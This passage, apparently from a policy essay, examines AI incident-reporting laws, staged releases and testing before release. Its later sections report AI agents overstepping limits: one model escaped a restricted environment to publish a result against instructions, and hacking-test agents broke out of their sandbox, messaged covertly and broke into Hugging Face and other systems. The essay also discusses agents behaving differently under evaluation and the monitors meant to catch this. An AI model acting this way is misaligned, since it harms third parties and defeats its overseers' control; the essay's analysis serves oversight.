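Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Developers must report to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The state is also the first to require what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls independent safety audits. According to METR, from 2028 the auditor will check each year whether a large developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework, but won't assess whether its models are safe. The audit could therefore reveal that a developer ignored its own procedure for handling incidents,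 but not that the procedure misses wrong doses.

California's second law, SB 813, doesn't require anyone to report incidents. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but they may want to, because an audit to a recognised standard will be relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. In Shavell's terms, the state is using liability to encourage something it chose not to require. Recognised organisations must report annually on their methods, so the public may learn how they test without necessarily seeing the results.

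### Would real incidents trigger these duties?

Counting reports will not show how well centrally designed evaluations anticipate deployment failures, because a low count might mean few incidents or unclear reporting rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most reporting provisions name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Only three set both a deadline and a penalty for not reporting, and two of those originate in the EU.

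In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used eight criteria of their own, drawn partly from existing laws, to judge which of ten incidents would call for an international response. Five met the threshold, two led to a lower-level alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, led to no action. The exercise tested their criteria, not the laws themselves. They also chose the incidents, so the proportions are weak evidence about AI incidents in general.

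The reporting duties in the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly apply only after harm has occurred, but a developer may see a model help someone work on a weapon and never learn what that person did next. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report a single case of smallpox whether or not anyone dies.

The laws also treat incidents one at a time. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images per hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one such image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would rate 4 or 5. European rules for banks already require them to combine computer failures with the same cause. If AI laws did the same, errors over "rounds", dialysis and alternate Fridays might qualify as one serious incident.

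Delusions that users develop over months have no clear beginning or end, so they fit poorly into laws that require developers to report incidents. If any such delusion triggered a report, developers would have to report constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set level. An AI developer could likewise report when the share of conversations showing signs of mania rises well above its usual level. Developers would first need to agree on what they are counting, because a change of grader could otherwise trigger a report or hide a real increase.

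A much larger study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), looked for signs that companies had followed nine provisions, including Articles 72 and 73 of the EU Act. It narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, among other cases. A program then searched the reports for words and other details suggesting compliance.

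For 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Among incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to the authorities. Companies had withdrawn or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, mostly after the harm had occurred.

These figures show how seldom the public record contains evidence of monitoring or reporting. They don't show that companies broke the law, because the EU's high-risk duties did not apply to any of these incidents, and many happened outside Europe. The news articles in the database would also rarely mention a confidential report to a regulator.

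Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on comparing incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring with those that outsiders discovered. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of these, 87.5% fully or partly met the EU monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of those discovered by outsiders. But the study used how an incident was detected as one of its signs of monitoring, so a large difference was almost inevitable. They acknowledge that the company-detected group is small and that failures which companies find and fix privately may never enter the database.

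### Where information stopped in the Medicare case

A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long information can take to reach a government. The access to Medicare happened in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September.

A legal deadline could have shortened only the wait after OpenAI's discovery in August. With a 72-hour limit, the government would have known by 3 September at the latest. With a 15-day limit, it would have known sooner than it did only if the discovery came before 26 August. Shortening the one to three months before OpenAI knew would have required better monitoring, either at OpenAI or of the Medicare system.

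The American state laws might not have helped in any case. Under SB 53, access to a government system isn't a critical safety incident unless it leads to one of the law's extreme harms or involves a model deceiving its developer. Even if California had received a report, it might not have passed it on, because the law doesn't list foreign governments among the recipients to whom the state may forward reports.

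### The case against heavy reporting

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends extending companies' reporting duty under Article 73 to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. It notes that volunteers now do most of the work of collecting incidents.

A duty that broad would be expensive, especially for small companies. OpenAI can employ a team to write reports, but a company that makes a note-taking app might have to take its only engineer off fixing the failure to write one. Very short deadlines make this worse because they require a report when the company knows least about what went wrong. California lets developers amend a report later but doesn't generally require it, so the first version may be the only one.

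Penalties for failing to report can also make reports less useful. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) argues that when fines for not reporting suspicious transactions are too high, banks report transactions they don't really suspect, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. An AI developer's lawyers might similarly advise it to report every odd answer, in wording too vague to be used against it in a lawsuit.

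Suppose a regulator can investigate 200 reports a year. A narrow duty produces 100 reports, and 50 of them reveal something important. A broad duty produces 10,000, of which 200 are important. If staff choose 200 of these at random, they will find about 4 important ones, so they learn much less than under the narrow duty, even though companies have reported more. To find 50, they would have to pick out important reports at more than 12 times the rate expected by chance.

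Software could do some of the sorting, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that developers already struggle with the number of alerts from their own monitors. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A regulator that relied on automated alerts to reduce its workload could therefore miss many failures that only people notice.

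European medical device rules offer a way to reduce the number of reports without losing the information. Manufacturers normally report each serious incident separately, but once they have identified the cause of a recurring problem, they can agree with the authorities to send periodic summaries instead. Similarly, the note-taker's maker could describe the first error over "rounds" in full, with the dictation and the draft, and then report only how many more it finds.

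## When failures must be found before release

Most reporting duties begin only after an AI system has harmed somebody. This is acceptable if the first harms are minor and lead to a correction, and OpenAI's release policy relies on that usually happening. Some kinds of harm don't follow this pattern, so a developer has to find the failures that cause them before the system can reach anyone it might hurt.

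### The case for learning from use

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases gradually more capable systems and uses its experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on a view of how AI progresses. The company once expected a single leap from toy systems to world-changing ones. The only way to practise for such a leap is to treat current models with more caution than they seem to need, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, one of its early language models. It now expects a long series of smaller steps, in which watching people use the current model is the best preparation for the next. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* argues that gradual release also gives society time to adjust.

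OpenAI's argument depends on four premises, though OpenAI doesn't list them one by one. Some failures must be impossible to foresee, since otherwise the developer could test for them. The early harms must also be small, somebody must notice them quickly, and the developer must be able to correct them.

Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, argued that this document subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection shows why the premises matter. A developer can reasonably release a model and look for problems afterwards if all four premises hold, but should have good evidence of safety first if any of them fails.

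OpenAI allows for exceptions, accepting that some future models may carry risks that outweigh their benefits. It says it might test such models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools or technologies they have developed. The disagreement is therefore largely about which models need these restrictions and who has to prove that they do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt tests of a model by itself for a different reason. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that one usually can't ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline, because the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never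 receives. A model guaranteed never to help with phishing would have to refuse to write emails. Disinformation poses a similar problem, because someone can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They limit this claim mostly to misuse, and accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think it makes sense to study models when the worry is people relying on flawed medical advice, which is closer to the rural clinic's problem. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely.

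The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming to show what new things attackers will be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. Such a warning is most useful before attackers have the model, so even their argument supports some testing before release.

### What a small first release saves

A simple formula shows when learning from use is a good bargain:

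expected harm before correction = failure rate × exposure × delay × severity

The failure rate is the number of failures per conversation, exposure is the number of conversations per day, delay is the number of days until the developer corrects the problem, and severity is the harm each failure does.

Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with a chatbot, and a new version fails in one of every 100,000. A full release produces 10,000 failures a day, while a staged release that starts with 1% of traffic produces 100. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, the failure has a 95% chance of occurring within about 300,000 conversations, which 1% of traffic reaches in about 43 minutes. If the developer takes three days to fix the problem, the staged release causes 300 failures instead of 30,000. For a fault that wastes a few minutes of someone's time, a staged release is much better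 than months of testing that might not find it.

A developer can also make failures less severe by choosing where to deploy a system first. If a pharmacist checks every prescription during the note-taker's first month at the clinic, the pharmacist can correct a wrong dose with a phone call.

Although the failure occurs within those 43 minutes, somebody still has to recognise it. If a correction took seven months, the time OpenAI took to produce its first estimate of users' delusions, even a release held at 1% of traffic would produce about 21,000 cases, compared with 30,000 from a full release corrected in three days.

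No developer is likely to hold a release at 1% for seven months. If it widens access to everyone after a week with no visible problems, and the harm from a failure becomes visible only 60 days after launch, about 700 failures will occur in the first week and 530,000 in the next 53 days. An immediate full release would have produced 600,000, so the trial avoids only about 12% of them. A staged release works very well for failures that people notice at once, but it does little about harm that takes weeks to develop unless each stage also lasts for weeks.

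The calculation changes when a failure is catastrophic. If each failure in the example killed thousands of people, the 43-minute trial would be expected to cause three such disasters. Detecting the problem with 95% confidence would not make the trial a success.

Such a failure would have to be far rarer to escape attention in testing, but a limited trial would probably miss it too. Suppose the failure occurs once in 10 billion conversations. A ten-day trial on 1% of traffic covers 100 million conversations and has about a 1% chance of including it. The trial will almost certainly end without incident, the developer will widen access, and at full traffic the disaster will happen about once every ten days. If the disaster itself is the only possible evidence of the failure, the trial can reveal the failure only by causing the disaster.

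A trial can still help if milder events give a warning. For example, the developer might discover that users were getting partway towards something dangerous before a filter stopped them. But the developer would need to know beforehand what counts as a near miss. A trial limited to trusted users is safer but reveals less about misuse, because it leaves out the people most likely to attempt it.

### Irreversible, hidden and delayed harms, and harms to other people

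The strongest of the four premises is that some failures can't be foreseen, as the clinic doctors' habit of dictating in fragments illustrates. But this is a reason to learn from use, which can start with a few staff or a supervised pilot. The developer also can't infer from this premise how bad an unforeseen failure will be. If the failure is also irreversible, neither a test nor a correction will help, and the developer's best protection is to limit what the system can reach.

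Whether early harms are small depends partly on whose harms the developer counts. Some fall on people who aren't the model's users, such as those who receive phishing emails or a woman whose photograph someone turns into a sexual image. Limiting a trial to 1% of users doesn't limit how many other people it may expose, and those people can't give feedback through the product. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, everyone has to judge images differently now that any of them might be AI-generated.

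They propose measuring marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. In 2024 they considered the marginal risk of openly available models low for finding software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. The comparison is sensible for one release, but the baseline changes with every model, so small increases can add up. If ten releases each raise a risk by 10% over the one before, the total risk is about 2.6 times its original level.

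Developers also can't count on learning of a failure quickly, since a person who gets useful help with a crime won't report the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that hosts its own model can look for misuse afterwards. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an account with hundreds of queries reveals more about its owner's purpose than a single query. But they found little public evidence of how well such checks worked.

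Developers can fix a product more often than they can reverse its effects. OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update didn't undo any decisions people had made while the update was live. A developer also can't take back information that has spread or a model that people have downloaded. For these harms, the delay in the formula never ends, so a small first release may only postpone most of the damage.

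### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers and government institutes therefore test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, above all in biology, chemistry and hacking. These tests depend more on expert knowledge than on users' knowledge, so they fall under Hayek's exception for science. A biologist knows which stages of laboratory work most people fail at, and these vary far less from place to place than the meaning of "rounds" does. Most users couldn't judge whether an answer about a pathogen was correct, so an evaluator would probably learn more about such dangers from a brief consultation with the right specialist than from a very large number of ordinary conversations.

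The tests can still miss real conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that obtaining materials, handling live organisms and spreading the result are harder parts of making a biological weapon than finding information. They criticise an early OpenAI study on these grounds. It sensibly compared people using a language model with people using only the internet, but it measured how well they found information, not whether AI would help with the physical work. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, still emphasises equipment and tacit skill. A written test can't easily measure help with tacit skill, and a realistic laboratory trial is slow and potentially dangerous.

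Hacking is easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. But evaluators usually reduce the product's safeguards for these tests, which can change the result. In one hacking test, OpenAI measured how often one of its models compromised surrounding systems and found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold.

Agents also sometimes behave worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how OpenAI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the two settings. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved its results substantially in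 opposite directions. The models may have done badly partly because they misread what the test was for. If so, an evaluator might hold back a model because of failures that customers would rarely see.

Developers also have a reason not to search thoroughly for failures. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company can avoid bad publicity by training its model not to give a particular dangerous answer. But if it builds the best possible hacking system and finds that the system works, it may have no fix and will have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous tool. They want independent testers to lead this work, although they warn that testers' funding can also create biases.

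Even a perfect test helps only if someone can act on the result. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a dangerous model would only briefly delay access to similar capabilities. They compare restrictions on AI with the American government's failed attempt to limit encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They would rather spend money on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, through measures such as security testing for schools and hospitals and better screening of synthetic biology orders. They accept restrictions based on anticipated harm only when the justification is stronger than usual.

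But they consider voluntary testing before release one of the milder forms of government intervention, and say it could give defenders more time to prepare. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much defenders can do in a few months. They can fix many software flaws in that time, but protecting against a new biological danger may require laws, equipment and the cooperation of many companies, so the case for holding back a model is stronger when the risk is biological.

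### When the harm comes before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* disputed an assumption behind all of this, that people are safe from a model until its release. Crash-testing cars before they are sold makes sense because an unsold car endangers almost nobody. An unreleased AI model can do harm if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues unintended goals while the developer's own staff are using it. METR points out that training is harder to reverse than release in one respect, because a company can stop offering a model to the public, but somebody may steal the model's weights as long as the company keeps them.

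METR still considers testing before release necessary. It also wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities before training and test for them before staff use a model widely. It recommends stronger security, monitoring of internal use, public disclosure of how companies make these decisions and better protection for whistleblowers. METR compares AI with research on dangerous pathogens, where safety rules apply long before there is a product to sell.

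Two sets of incidents in 2026 bore this out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model designed to work alone for long periods behaved when the company's staff used it. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post a result only to an internal channel, but under the rules of the public contest it was working on, participants were supposed to post openly. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the result.

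OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries in the contest credited the discovery, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The result was harmless and apparently useful, but if the post had contained someone's private data, it would have been just as hard to take back.

After pausing the model, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed a few of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

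OpenAI believes the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, which is fair, because a small, closely watched deployment found failures that its tests had missed. But the deployment worked because few people had access, staff were monitoring the model and the company could stop it. The experience is much weaker evidence for a public release, where the developer has less control over all three. The model had also acted outside the company before any customer used it.

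OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators established that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left the new safeguards off for those agents because they were taking a test of hacking ability.

The test asked agents to exploit software flaws inside an environment with no direct access to the internet. Agents stuck on their tasks got out of the environment, shared discoveries through channels they weren't supposed to have, and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered parts of OpenAI's own network and the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, another cloud company.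 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

The number of users is a poor measure of exposure for systems that can act on their own. The model mainly responsible for the harm had no customers, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The companies it harmed had not agreed to take part in the test.

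Two features of the test made it more dangerous than ordinary use. First, OpenAI had removed protections to measure the models' full ability. That aim is reasonable, but it means the evaluator runs the most dangerous version of the model. Second, OpenAI had given the agents problems that might have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

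OpenAI also had early signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the security team repaired the affected system after an outage and allowed testing to resume. The leaders handling the outage didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating. As with the GPT-4o update, people inside the company knew part of what was happening, but the right decision-makers didn't find out in time. A developer that can miss such signs for weeks in its own laboratory can't safely assume it will notice hidden harms quickly after a release.

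OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using knowledge of the incident. But monitors of this kind already existed in July, and OpenAI had not applied them to this evaluation.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested this allegation.

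### Checks before training and internal use

If the danger now begins before release, developers need earlier checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

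Dangerous-capability tests need some of the same precautions as the work they are meant to inform. A developer can isolate the test from outside systems, monitor the agents throughout and reward them for stopping when a task is impossible. OpenAI has begun to do all three. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation and reinforcement learning run that uses tools.

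After a serious alert, OpenAI staff must also now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, the reverse of the tendency Brundage criticised. But a system that can act faster than its supervisors can read can do a lot in 30 minutes, so the pause would have to be automatic for the worst failures. OpenAI says it is working towards this.
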